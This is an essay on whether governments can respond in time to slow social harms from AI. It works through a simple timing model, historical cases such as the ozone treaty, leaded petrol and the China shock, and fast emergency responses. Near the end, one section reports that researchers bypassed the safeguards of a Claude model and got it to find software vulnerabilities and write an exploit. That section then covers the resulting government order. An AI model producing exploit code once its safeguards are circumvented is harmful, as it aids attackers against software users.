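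*The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns that AI could compress years of progress into months and make rules obsolete within months of taking effect. Rules about the models themselves, such as a threshold based on computing power, could plausibly become obsolete that quickly. But social harms will not necessarily develop in months, because they may depend on things that change more slowly than the models contributing to them.

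### The compression condition

Whether a response comes in time depends on four quantities. Let *H* be the number of years a harm would take to go from first sign to entrenchment without AI, and *R* the response time without AI. AI speeds up the harm by a factor *a* and the institutions by a factor *b*. The response comes in time only if

*H*/*a* > *R*/*b*.

The numbers below are illustrative. Without AI, a harm would take 30 years to become entrenched (*H* = 30) and a government would take 8 years to respond (*R* = 8). If AI makes the harm ten times faster (*a* = 10) but does not speed up the government (*b* = 1), the harm becomes entrenched after three years, and the response arrives five years late.

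The response comes too late once *a*/*b* reaches *H*/*R*, which is 3.75 in this example. If AI made the harm ten times faster, the government would have to become more than 2.67 times faster to act in time. If both sped up by the same factor, the government would still act in time however large the factor, just as Kennedy would if he could think ten times faster.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a widening gap between what AI can do and people's ability to control it does not prove that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have had plenty of margin to begin with.

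It is unlikely that AI could speed up every part of a harm tenfold. Let *s* be the share of the original time that AI can shorten. The rest takes as long as before, so the harm takes

*H*(1 − *s* + *s*/*a*) years.

Suppose a harm takes 30 years to develop, and AI makes the first half of that process (*s* = 0.5) ten times faster (*a* = 10). The first 15 years shrink to 1.5 and the other 15 stay the same, so the harm takes 16.5 years and an eight-year response is in time. With the same speedup, the response is late only if *s* is above about 0.81.

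| Share of the harm that AI can speed up | Years to entrenchment if that share becomes twice as fast | Years to entrenchment if that share becomes ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.3 | 23.3 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 16.5 |
| 75% | 18.8 | 9.8 |
| 90% | 16.5 | 5.7 |
| 100% | 15.0 | 3.0 |

Even if AI doubled the speed of the whole harm, which is roughly the speedup METR estimated for Anthropic's progress, this response would still be in time. If the slow steps alone take longer than eight years, the response will be in time no matter how much AI speeds up the others. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck in AI research, faster coding can raise total output by only a limited amount.

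The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that AI does not change their order. AI might instead let a harm skip a slow step. If a firm needs five years to retrain its managers to work with AI, a competitor that starts with no managers to retrain may not have to wait.

A harm can also grow a great deal before it becomes entrenched. If it doubles every *T* years, then during a response time of *R* years it grows by a factor of

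2^(*R*/*T*).

If a response takes eight years to take effect, a harm that doubles every ten years grows about 1.7-fold in that time. If AI makes the harm grow ten times faster, it doubles every year and grows 256-fold. Halving the response time to four years would reduce this to 16-fold. A harm that affected 1% of accounting firms at the start could not grow 256-fold, because it would reach every firm within seven years.

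However, faster growth can make a harm easier to notice. Suppose a government takes eight years to respond to a harm, and spends the first four waiting for it to grow large enough to show up clearly in statistics. If the harm grows five times faster, it reaches that size in less than ten months, and the total response time falls to 4.8 years. If the faster harm takes six years to arrive, the government responds in time, whereas a fixed eight-year response would have been two years late.

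At ten times the speed, the harm would take three years and the response 4.4 years, so the same government would still be late. Economists can see a fall in junior hiring and still disagree about its cause, so the size of a harm is not always the main obstacle to a response.

Rapid progress can also make recognition harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months later, after extensive access to Anthropic's private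 data. A government without such access would probably have taken longer.

### Three harms

Whether the condition holds depends on the harm, because some harms depend more than others on steps that AI can speed up. The table below divides the time that each of three harms takes to arrive into years that AI could shorten and years that depend on people, contracts or buildings. The figures are again illustrative, and the next-to-last column assumes that AI makes the first part ten times faster.

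| Harm | Years AI could shorten | Years that wait | Total without AI speed-up | Total with AI speed-up | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of junior hiring | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10.5 | 8 |
| States needing citizens less | 30 | 10 | 40 | 13 | 8 to 14 |
| Market concentration | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4.8 | 5 |

#### Junior hiring

Suppose it takes five years for most accounting firms to stop hiring juniors, and another ten for so many experienced accountants to retire that few are left to train new ones. Better AI could shorten the first five years considerably, because a firm that trusts its software can stop hiring within one recruiting season. But it would not shorten the next ten, because accountants would still reach retirement age at the same time. Even if almost all firms stopped hiring within six months, a government that needed eight years to respond would have two and a half years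 to spare.

Faster progress in AI before the first sign does not change this calculation. If AI becomes reliable at routine checking in 2028 instead of 2035, hiring falls seven years earlier, but the experienced accountants still take ten years to retire after firms stop hiring. The government does, however, have seven fewer years to prepare before hiring falls.

The response could still be late if experienced accountants left the profession before retirement age. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that might cause this, called anticipatory disinvestment. Firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, and the resulting shortage makes that replacement more likely. The expectation can have this effect before the technology works. CFG cites Duolingo, a language-learning company that told its teams to show that AI could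 not do a job before hiring a person for it.

If mid-career accountants left for the same reason, the ten-year wait might shrink to four. The harm would then arrive in four and a half years, far too soon for an eight-year response. So far, payroll records do not show such an exodus of older workers.

#### States that need their citizens less

Kulveit and colleagues use the term gradual disempowerment for a process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small changes. No AI system has to rebel or seize power. Firms and governments replace people with AI because it works better or costs less, and those that refuse fall behind their competitors.

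Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people partly because they need them, and warn that AI could reduce that need. Citizens can vote, but governments also depend on them for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that impoverishes its workers loses revenue, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did most of the work and guarded the state, a government could neglect its citizens with much less risk to its revenue or power.

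They compare this to rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Their governments can often keep the army and the elite loyal by distributing the money. But democracy can survive when a state has another source of income. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it discovered large oil reserves, and it has remained one.

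Attempts to solve one part of the problem might make another worse. A government could tax AI companies and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. They would have enough to live on, but they would depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

AI could speed up the replacement of office workers much more than the later steps. An automated army needs factories and weapons, which governments buy through long contracts. Shifting the tax system from wages to the profits of AI companies usually takes legislation. In a democracy, removing people's right to vote would normally take constitutional changes and the cooperation of courts. The slow procedures that delay a response would therefore delay much of this harm too, unless a government ignored them.

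In the table, replacing workers takes three years with AI instead of thirty, and the later steps take ten. The total of 13 years leaves enough time for an eight-year response, but not if officials need ten years to recognise the problem instead of four. Slow recognition is quite likely because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, economic output and living standards could rise while people's influence declined. The obvious figure to watch is the share of national income that goes to workers, but they report that it has stayed around 60% in the United States for more than a century, so the process is not yet visible on that measure.

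This harm may also weaken the response to it. Workers who can strike and who pay most of the taxes have considerable power to demand a new law. If they lose that power as the harm develops, a decision that would take two years at the start might take five or ten later. In the compression condition, *b* would then fall below 1, so a response could be late even if AI sped up the harm only moderately.

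Kulveit and colleagues offer a theory of how these steps could lead to one another, but few measurements of how fast any of them would happen. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that giving decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, since they may still be able to replace the systems or take the decisions back. Evidence that firms are automating office work would therefore support only the first steps of the theory.

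#### Market concentration

AI could also help one or a few companies gain so much control over a market that competitors cannot catch up. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a small lead becomes proportionally larger if growth keeps accelerating. Suppose one company is always six months ahead of its nearest rival. If model capability doubles every year, its models are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If the doubling time falls to three months, the same lead makes them four times as capable.

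A company with a better model won't hold its market for long if customers can switch to a rival's next release, so it has to turn its lead into a more durable advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest it might buy up scarce materials, sign exclusive deals for sites that can generate electricity, or file enormous numbers of patents. CFG expects control over chips and data centres to concentrate power too.

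AI can speed up research, patent applications and contract drafting, but it can do much less to shorten the time it takes to build a data centre and connect it to the electricity grid. This delay limits how quickly both the leader and its competitors can expand. If the leader already has its buildings and electricity supply, the delay helps it keep its position.

Competition authorities usually do not need a new law to act against a dominant company, but their cases can take years. The US government sued Google over its dominance of internet search in October 2020. A judge ruled against Google in August 2024 and decided on remedies in September 2025, almost five years after the case began.

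In the table, a response to market concentration that takes five years would be seven years early without AI's speed-up and about two months late with it. A real response might be later, because an authority has to notice the problem and investigate before it can sue, and the leading company can appeal. Even if a court then ended that company's exclusive contracts, a new competitor might need several more years to build data centres.

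## When a late response can still repair the harm

A response that comes years late may still repair the harm. Lateness matters most when waiting makes a harm much harder to repair. The fourth premise concerns harms that nobody can repair at acceptable cost by the time the response comes. The Collingridge dilemma implies that control becomes costlier with time, but past harms differ widely in how fast the cost rises and how much a late response could still repair.

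### Three kinds of reversibility

What a late response can achieve depends on what happens once the cause has gone:

1. Some harms stop when their cause stops. If navigation software sends lorries past a school, the noise ends on the day someone corrects the route.
2. Some harms persist, but money or other help can make up for them. A translator who earns less for three years because of AI could get the lost income back, if someone were willing to pay it.
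3. Some harms are irreversible, such as a death or a brain injury. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) treats research as irreversible too, because people who have learnt to build a bomb will always know how. Similarly, a company that lets anyone download an AI model cannot recall the copies.

Suppose a harm affects 1,000 new people a year and the government acts five years late, so that 5,000 people suffer it. If the harm ends when its cause does, there is nothing left to repair. If each person has lost $10,000, repairing the damage costs $50 million. If each has an injury that will last another 40 years, the delay leads to 200,000 person-years of injury, and no payment can end the injuries.

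An irreversible harm is entrenched for the victim as soon as it happens. But slow harms usually reach people one after another, so a government that acts too late to protect the first victims can still protect everyone else. The compression condition leaves this out because it compares the response time with a single date of entrenchment.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, issued its first global statement on the danger in 1975 (WMO, 2025). In May 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. Governments adopted the Montreal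 Protocol, the treaty that restricts CFCs, in September 1987.

The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, but little more than two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. Molina and Rowland had worked out the danger from chemistry before anyone had seen the damage, so governments could act early. The United States, for example, banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. No theory of AI's social effects is yet precise enough to support a comparable warning.

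Countries have phased out almost 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals banned under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The ozone layer is recovering slowly because one common CFC stays in the atmosphere for about a century. Levels of ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole appeared. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites a 2022 assessment that expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 79 years after the treaty.

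The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of this recovery, because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusual winds. One of the scientists involved estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their peak.

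An exemption in the treaty may also delay the repair. Negotiators left out chemicals that factories use as ingredients in other products, because they expected this use to decline and very little of the chemicals to leak. Use has instead risen by 163% since 2000. Down To Earth reports a study that found the leaks could delay recovery by about seven years.

A much later treaty would have left far more damage to repair. In a simulation that the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues published in 2009, CFC production kept growing by 3% a year and the world lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. Governments took 13 years to agree on a treaty, which was early enough to prevent most of the possible damage but too late for people who developed skin cancer because of the thinner ozone layer.

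The ozone layer is the most hopeful of the historical cases, but it had advantages that may not apply to AI's slow harms. Only a few companies made CFCs, and they could sell substitutes instead. Sunlight also constantly produces new ozone, so the layer, unlike a lost profession, rebuilds itself once the chemicals destroying it are gone.

### Leaded petrol

An opinion article in Business and Finance points out that the engineer Thomas Midgley invented both Freon, an early CFC, and tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that stops engines knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, and some public health experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. In 1926 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General concluded that there were no good grounds for a ban.

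The Environmental Protection Agency issued its first general limits on lead in petrol in 1973, almost fifty years after workers died making the lead additive in 1924. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Exposure to lead fell quickly once governments acted. The average level of lead in Americans' blood dropped by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, according to *The Decline in Blood Lead Levels in the United States* (Pirkle and colleagues, 1994). Much of the drop came from petrol with less lead, though food companies had also stopped using lead to seal cans.

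The injury to people who had already breathed in the lead did not go away. Lead harms the developing brain, and removing it afterwards does not seem to help. In a trial that Rogan and colleagues published in 2001, 780 toddlers with raised lead levels received either a drug that removes lead from the blood or a placebo. The drug lowered lead levels, but three years later the treated children did no better than the placebo group on tests of intelligence and behaviour. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

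The ban therefore came far too late for several generations, but in time for every child born since. If AI causes harms of this kind, each year of delay will add victims, but a late measure will still be worth taking. Harms to children are the most likely to be of this kind, because children pass through some stages of development only once. So far there is no evidence that harm to children from AI lasts as long as harm from lead, and a pupil who learns less because a chatbot does the homework can still partly catch up.

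Leaded petrol is also a poor example of technology outrunning institutions, because the additive hardly changed in fifty years. The case shows that institutions can be disastrously late even when a technology is not changing quickly. The additive's manufacturers paid for much of the research on its safety and disputed the evidence against it.

### The China shock

American imports from China grew rapidly in the 1990s, and faster after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Economists call this growth, which slowed around 2010, the China shock. It is probably the closest of the three cases to what people fear from AI at work, because it made many goods cheaper while a minority of people lost their livelihoods.

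Areas that competed with Chinese factories adjusted very slowly. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2016), in *The China Shock*, report that wages and the share of people in the labour force stayed low there for at least ten years after the shock began, while unemployment stayed high. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, cite an estimate that the average worker in an exposed industry lost a total of about half a year's pay between 1992 and 2007, compared with workers in other industries.

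The areas later recovered, but many of their workers did not. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used records of individual workers from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, the number of jobs in the affected areas rose above its earlier level, but young adults and immigrants starting their first American job took almost all of the new jobs. Few former factory workers moved into them, and the workers who had been there from the start never fully recovered their lost earnings. Autor and colleagues also found that the share of the local population in work stayed low.

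Someone who looked only at the number of jobs would have concluded that these places had recovered. The same could happen with AI. Total employment might look healthy in 2040 because new workers had taken new kinds of jobs, even though translators and bookkeepers who lost their work in 2028 were still worse off.

Officials had little reason to expect the damage, because early research suggested that trade with low-wage countries would have only modest effects. *Places versus People* (2026), the final version of the study, acknowledges that economists noticed China's trade boom sooner than the disruption it caused. Autor, Dorn and Hanson published their first major estimate of the local effects, *The China Syndrome*, in 2013, after the surge in imports had ended.

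Most of the loss was income, which money can replace, but workers received very little compensation. The United States had a programme for these workers, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits. *The China Syndrome* estimated that for each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker in an area, government payments of all kinds rose by $58 per resident. Trade Adjustment Assistance provided 23 cents of that.

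A harm that money could repair can last for decades if nobody pays, so the distinction between compensable and irreversible harms is less reassuring than it appears. Compensation depends on the losers having enough political influence to demand it, and they would have less under the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The comparison with AI has limits. The China shock hit particular towns, where laid-off workers were all looking for jobs at once and local shops were losing customers. AI may affect office workers in large cities, who have more employers to choose from. But it may also affect many occupations at the same time, which would leave workers fewer safe ones to move into.

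### Slowing a technology to learn whether it is safe

If some harms are irreversible, slowing a technology down may be better than relying on a quick response later. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw. If it does, a "disaster" eventually reveals it, and every sector that uses the technology starts to suffer damage. Some of those sectors can go back to the old technology, but others can't. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

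In their numerical example, the chance of a flaw is 20%, a flaw takes 20 years on average to show itself, and half of the sectors that use the technology cannot switch back. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Each year without a disaster makes a flaw less likely. After *t* years without one, the remaining chance is

0.2*e*^(−0.05*t*) / (0.2*e*^(−0.05*t*) + 0.8).

A sector should adopt the technology once the gain from using it for a year exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster that year times the chance of getting stuck times the cost of being stuck. The least dangerous sectors pass this test first. The table shows the results for technologies that improve 0.6 and 1.8 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

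| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of a flaw | Sectors that should have adopted (0.6 points faster) | Sectors that should have adopted (1.8 points faster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more powerful technology takes longer to reach every sector. They assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a sector stuck with a rapidly improving technology suffers rapidly growing damage. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

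Private firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that even a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can be better than leaving the choice to firms.

The long delays depend on debatable assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey about existential risk from AI, and they acknowledge huge uncertainty about the numbers. They also guess that half of the sectors would be unable to switch back, and the case for waiting weakens as that share falls. If every sector could switch back freely, each could adopt the technology as soon as it outperformed the old one.

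Their model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. This is plausible for a flaw that researchers can find in a laboratory, but much less so for a slow social harm. Nobody can observe how AI affects accounting careers, for example, if no accounting firm uses it. Learning about such harms might require a trial in a few sectors, a possibility that Acemoglu and Lensman leave for future research. The value of waiting to legislate likewise depends on whether lawmakers learn anything in the meantime.

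### Slowing a technology so that workers can move

Two other models provide reasons to slow automation even when everyone knows its effects and the harm is lost income. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a new technology does the work of some occupations at a falling cost, and pay in those occupations falls with it. Everyone is eventually better off, but only a small share of the affected workers manage to move to better jobs each year.

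Lehr and Restrepo matched what happened to American workers in routine jobs after 1985 by assuming that only 2.7% left the declining occupation each year. At that rate, about three-quarters are still in it after ten years. For workers who competed with Chinese imports, the rate was 1.8%, which leaves more than four-fifths after ten years.

Lehr and Restrepo conclude that the best policy would have been a tax of 7.5% to 10% on the automation of routine jobs from 1985 to 1995, phased out afterward. The tax would have kept wages in the declining occupations higher while most workers were still in them. They estimate that automation reduced these workers' welfare by 1% to 3%, and that the tax would have eliminated this loss. A similar tax on Chinese imports would have helped less, reducing a loss of between 9.5% and 12% to just under 9%.

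Their case for a tax does not extend to slowing technological progress, from which they found no gain in either example. A small tax discourages only firms that would have saved almost nothing by automating, so society gives up very little. Slower progress, by contrast, denies the savings to every firm, including those that would have gained the most.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024) add in *Inefficient Automation* that workers often cannot borrow. A displaced worker who expects to earn more in five years would like to borrow against that income to pay the rent now, but banks will not make the loan. A dollar is therefore worth more to the worker today than it will be later. Firms ignore this when they decide how quickly to automate, so they automate faster than a government would want even if it cared only about efficiency and not about equality.

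In their estimates for the United States, half of the automation should take 22 years to complete instead of 16. A tax would achieve this by starting at about 5%, rising to 7% over ten years and falling to roughly zero by year 25. Displaced workers would gain the equivalent of 0.8% of their consumption, while other workers would lose 0.19% and later generations 0.08%.

In both models, slowing automation makes sense partly because governments cannot easily compensate the right people. Lehr and Restrepo note that wage subsidies aimed only at the disrupted occupations would compensate those workers without distorting production. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that giving displaced workers the same benefit in cash would cost about $20,000 each, and that the total would be orders of magnitude more than the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance.

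The slowdowns in these two models are mild compared with Acemoglu and Lensman's example, in which a technology goes almost unused for decades. This is mostly because the harms differ. Lost income justifies a moderate tax while people find new work, but a large and irreversible danger could justify keeping a technology out of most of the economy. Anyone who wants AI to slow down because of its effects on jobs needs to show that those effects go beyond lost income.

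### What delay costs

Slowing AI down also does harm, some of it irreversible. Suppose an AI system for reading medical scans would prevent 1,000 deaths a year. If regulators spend two years checking it before they approve it, 2,000 people it would have saved will die, and the later approval cannot undo those deaths. The article in Business and Finance makes a similar objection to a pause in AI development, arguing that a pause should rest on more than speculation about possible harms.

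The economic models probably understate the harm from delaying adoption. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology keeps improving at the same rate even if nobody uses it, so an economy that waits 30 years can adopt a far better version. But AI companies fund research partly from sales and learn from what their customers do. If few people could use AI, it would probably improve more slowly, and the benefits would be smaller as well as later.

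Irreversibility alone therefore does not justify delay, because delaying and going ahead can both cause losses that nobody can undo. The decision should depend on how large and how likely the losses from each are. A government can also avoid some of the trade-off by slowing only particular uses of AI. For example, it could restrict the use of AI to replace trainee auditors without keeping scan-reading systems out of hospitals.

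### Rebuilding lost expertise

In the story of the accountants, compensation could make up for much of what the unhired graduates and the clients lose, but the shortage of experienced accountants is harder to repair.

Firms could cause a shortage of experienced workers without abolishing junior posts. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models careers in which people must do junior work before senior work. Automating the junior work lowers junior pay and raises senior pay. Because people would rather be paid sooner, fewer choose these careers, and the supply of experienced workers shrinks. If the automation saves only a little money, the economy produces less than before.

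This happens in their model even though firms and workers respond sensibly and markets work perfectly. Any policy that prevented it would make someone worse off, such as the current seniors, who get higher pay without having had low pay as juniors. As evidence, Asriyan and colleagues show that American industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks lost more jobs, and that their workforces grew older on average. They have no data on AI and hiring. With realistic savings from robots, they find that total output still rises, but by much less than it otherwise would have.

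The time needed to rebuild the profession depends on how many people are left who can teach. Suppose the country needs 9,000 senior accountants, training takes ten years, and each senior can train two juniors at a time. If 3,000 seniors are left when the government acts, they can train the missing 6,000 in ten years. If only 1,000 are left, they can train 2,000 in the first ten years, and the resulting 3,000 need another ten to train the rest. If none are left, the country cannot start without outside help. Retirements would slow the rebuilding further.

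The early years of delay therefore do far less harm than the later ones, because most of the seniors are still at work and the country is missing only a few years' worth of juniors. A government that responds eight years after hiring stops could still fill the gap in the profession, but one that waits twenty years might have to start rebuilding with only a handful of teachers.

Britain has had to rebuild its expertise in designing nuclear submarines. It went for years without designing a new class, and many of its experienced designers retired or left. When the next class, the Astute, ran into serious trouble, the government brought in engineers from the American shipbuilder Electric Boat in 2003. The first submarine entered service in 2010, about five years late. Britain recovered the expertise, but only at great expense and because an ally still had it.

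AI might cause the same shortage in many countries at once, which would leave fewer foreign experts to hire. This is less likely because AI is spreading more slowly at work in Germany, France and Italy, so firms there may keep training juniors for longer. But accountants from those countries would still have to learn American tax law before they could teach it.

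## When governments have acted within weeks or months

Governments sometimes act much faster than the second premise implies. In 2008 the US Congress approved a $700 billion bank rescue 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models three days after their release. If governments can respond within weeks when the need is great, they might keep up even with a harm that AI has made ten times faster.

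| Measure | Trigger | Legal power | From trigger to binding action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue, 2008 | Lehman Brothers collapses | New statute | 18 days | The Treasury changed its plan within weeks |
| US pandemic relief, 2020 | The World Health Organization declares a pandemic | New statute | 16 days | Payments began in April, and fraud was widespread |
| China's generative AI rules, 2023 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Agency rules under existing laws | 8½ months | Chinese companies opened chatbots to the public |
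| US order against Anthropic, 2026 | Researchers find a way around a new model's safeguards | Existing export-control law | 3 days after the model's release | The government lifted the order after 18 days |
| EU ban on nudification apps, 2026 | The chatbot Grok produces sexualised images of real people | Amendment to a bill already under way | Almost 7 months to become law, 11 to apply | Official guidelines were still a draft when the ban began to apply |

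Cases chosen for their speed show that fast action is possible, but not how often it happens. Suppose governments face 200 serious problems in a decade and deal with five of them within a year. Someone searching for fast responses would find the same five if governments had faced only ten problems. Estimating the share of problems that get a fast response would require a list drawn up before anyone knew how governments responded.

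The times in the table also start from the event that prompted action, which can come years after the first detectable sign of the harm.

### Emergency spending in 2008 and 2020

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG under an emergency power dating from the 1930s. The Treasury also wanted to buy bad mortgage assets from banks, which required a new law. It sent Congress a three-page proposal that would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions.

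The House of Representatives rejected a longer version on 29 September by 228 votes to 205. Share prices fell sharply the same day, and four days later the House passed an amended bill. Members who had voted no saw an apparent consequence within hours, which rarely happens when a harm develops slowly. The Treasury then decided that buying shares in the banks would work better, and by mid-November it had dropped the plan it had presented to Congress.

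The US government responded to the crash within days, but it took more than a decade to respond to the risky mortgage lending that had built up over years and led to it. In 1994, Congress gave the Federal Reserve power to restrict abusive mortgages. The Fed adopted broad rules only in July 2008, when house prices had already been falling for about two years.

The US government responded quickly to the COVID-19 pandemic, even measured from the country's first confirmed case, which officials announced on 21 January 2020. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March. The Senate passed a relief act worth about $2.2 trillion by 96 votes to 0 on 25 March, and the president signed it two days later. Many households received their payments by mid-April because the tax authority already had their bank details.

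Unemployment benefits were harder to expand quickly, since states had to pay millions of new claimants through old computer systems with weak identity checks. GAO later estimated that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic. Some of that loss came from paying claims quickly, but checking every claim thoroughly would have left people who had just lost their jobs without money for rent.

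### China's rules on generative AI

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued rules on AI-generated content on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. The rules covered what the regulator called "deep synthesis" and required companies to label synthetic content. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, argues that ChatGPT made them obsolete almost immediately. The regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August.

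Neuillé overstates how badly the first rules failed. The 2023 rules still require companies to label generated images and videos as the 2022 rules specify, so the regulator mostly built on its earlier work.

The regulator and six other agencies could issue the 2023 rules under existing laws on cybersecurity and data, without a vote in the national legislature. They still had time to consult on a draft, which would have made companies guarantee that their training data was truthful. The final version instead requires companies to take effective steps to improve the data's quality. The agencies also exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public.

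China regulated chatbots before most of its people could use one. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there, and the Chinese company Baidu opened its chatbot to the general public on 31 August 2023, two weeks after the rules took effect. This is an exception to the Collingridge dilemma. But the rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and people who object to such censorship have little chance of stopping it in parliament or in court. China's agencies can move quickly partly because they face fewer of the checks that slow democracies.

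### The order against Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while only a small number of trusted organisations could use Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

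The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off the models for everyone.

The department could act this quickly because it used existing authority and needed nobody else's agreement. Export-control rules allow it to tell a single company, in a confidential letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic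 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the department's action the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

It is unclear whether the law allowed the order. The rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, but someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the model's code or weights (the numbers it learned in training). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department had treated cloud computing, which is similar in this respect, as a service outside the rules. It concludes that the order's legal basis "appears novel and uncertain". A company sued over the order on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, and Anthropic restored Fable to the public on 1 July.

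The binding order came within three days, but it is unclear whether it made anyone safer. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If so, hackers could have got this help from other models while Fable was offline. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Kessler said the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks, but the department's letter gave no details that outsiders could check.

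In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to models with new abilities that matter for national security.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

In early January 2026 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, including some of children, according to Euronews (2026). The European Commission opened an investigation under existing law, and X restricted the images of real people that Grok could generate. On 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, called for a ban on such tools, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026).

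The EU was already working on a bill, the Digital Omnibus, mainly to postpone parts of the AI Act. In March the Parliament added a ban on "nudifier" systems to its version, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Lawmakers had to finish by August for the postponement to work, so the ban benefited from a deadline unrelated to Grok. The ban became law in July and began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

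The ban covers far more than the product behind the scandal. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), companies may not sell a system intended to make intimate images of real people without their consent, or one that could foreseeably produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

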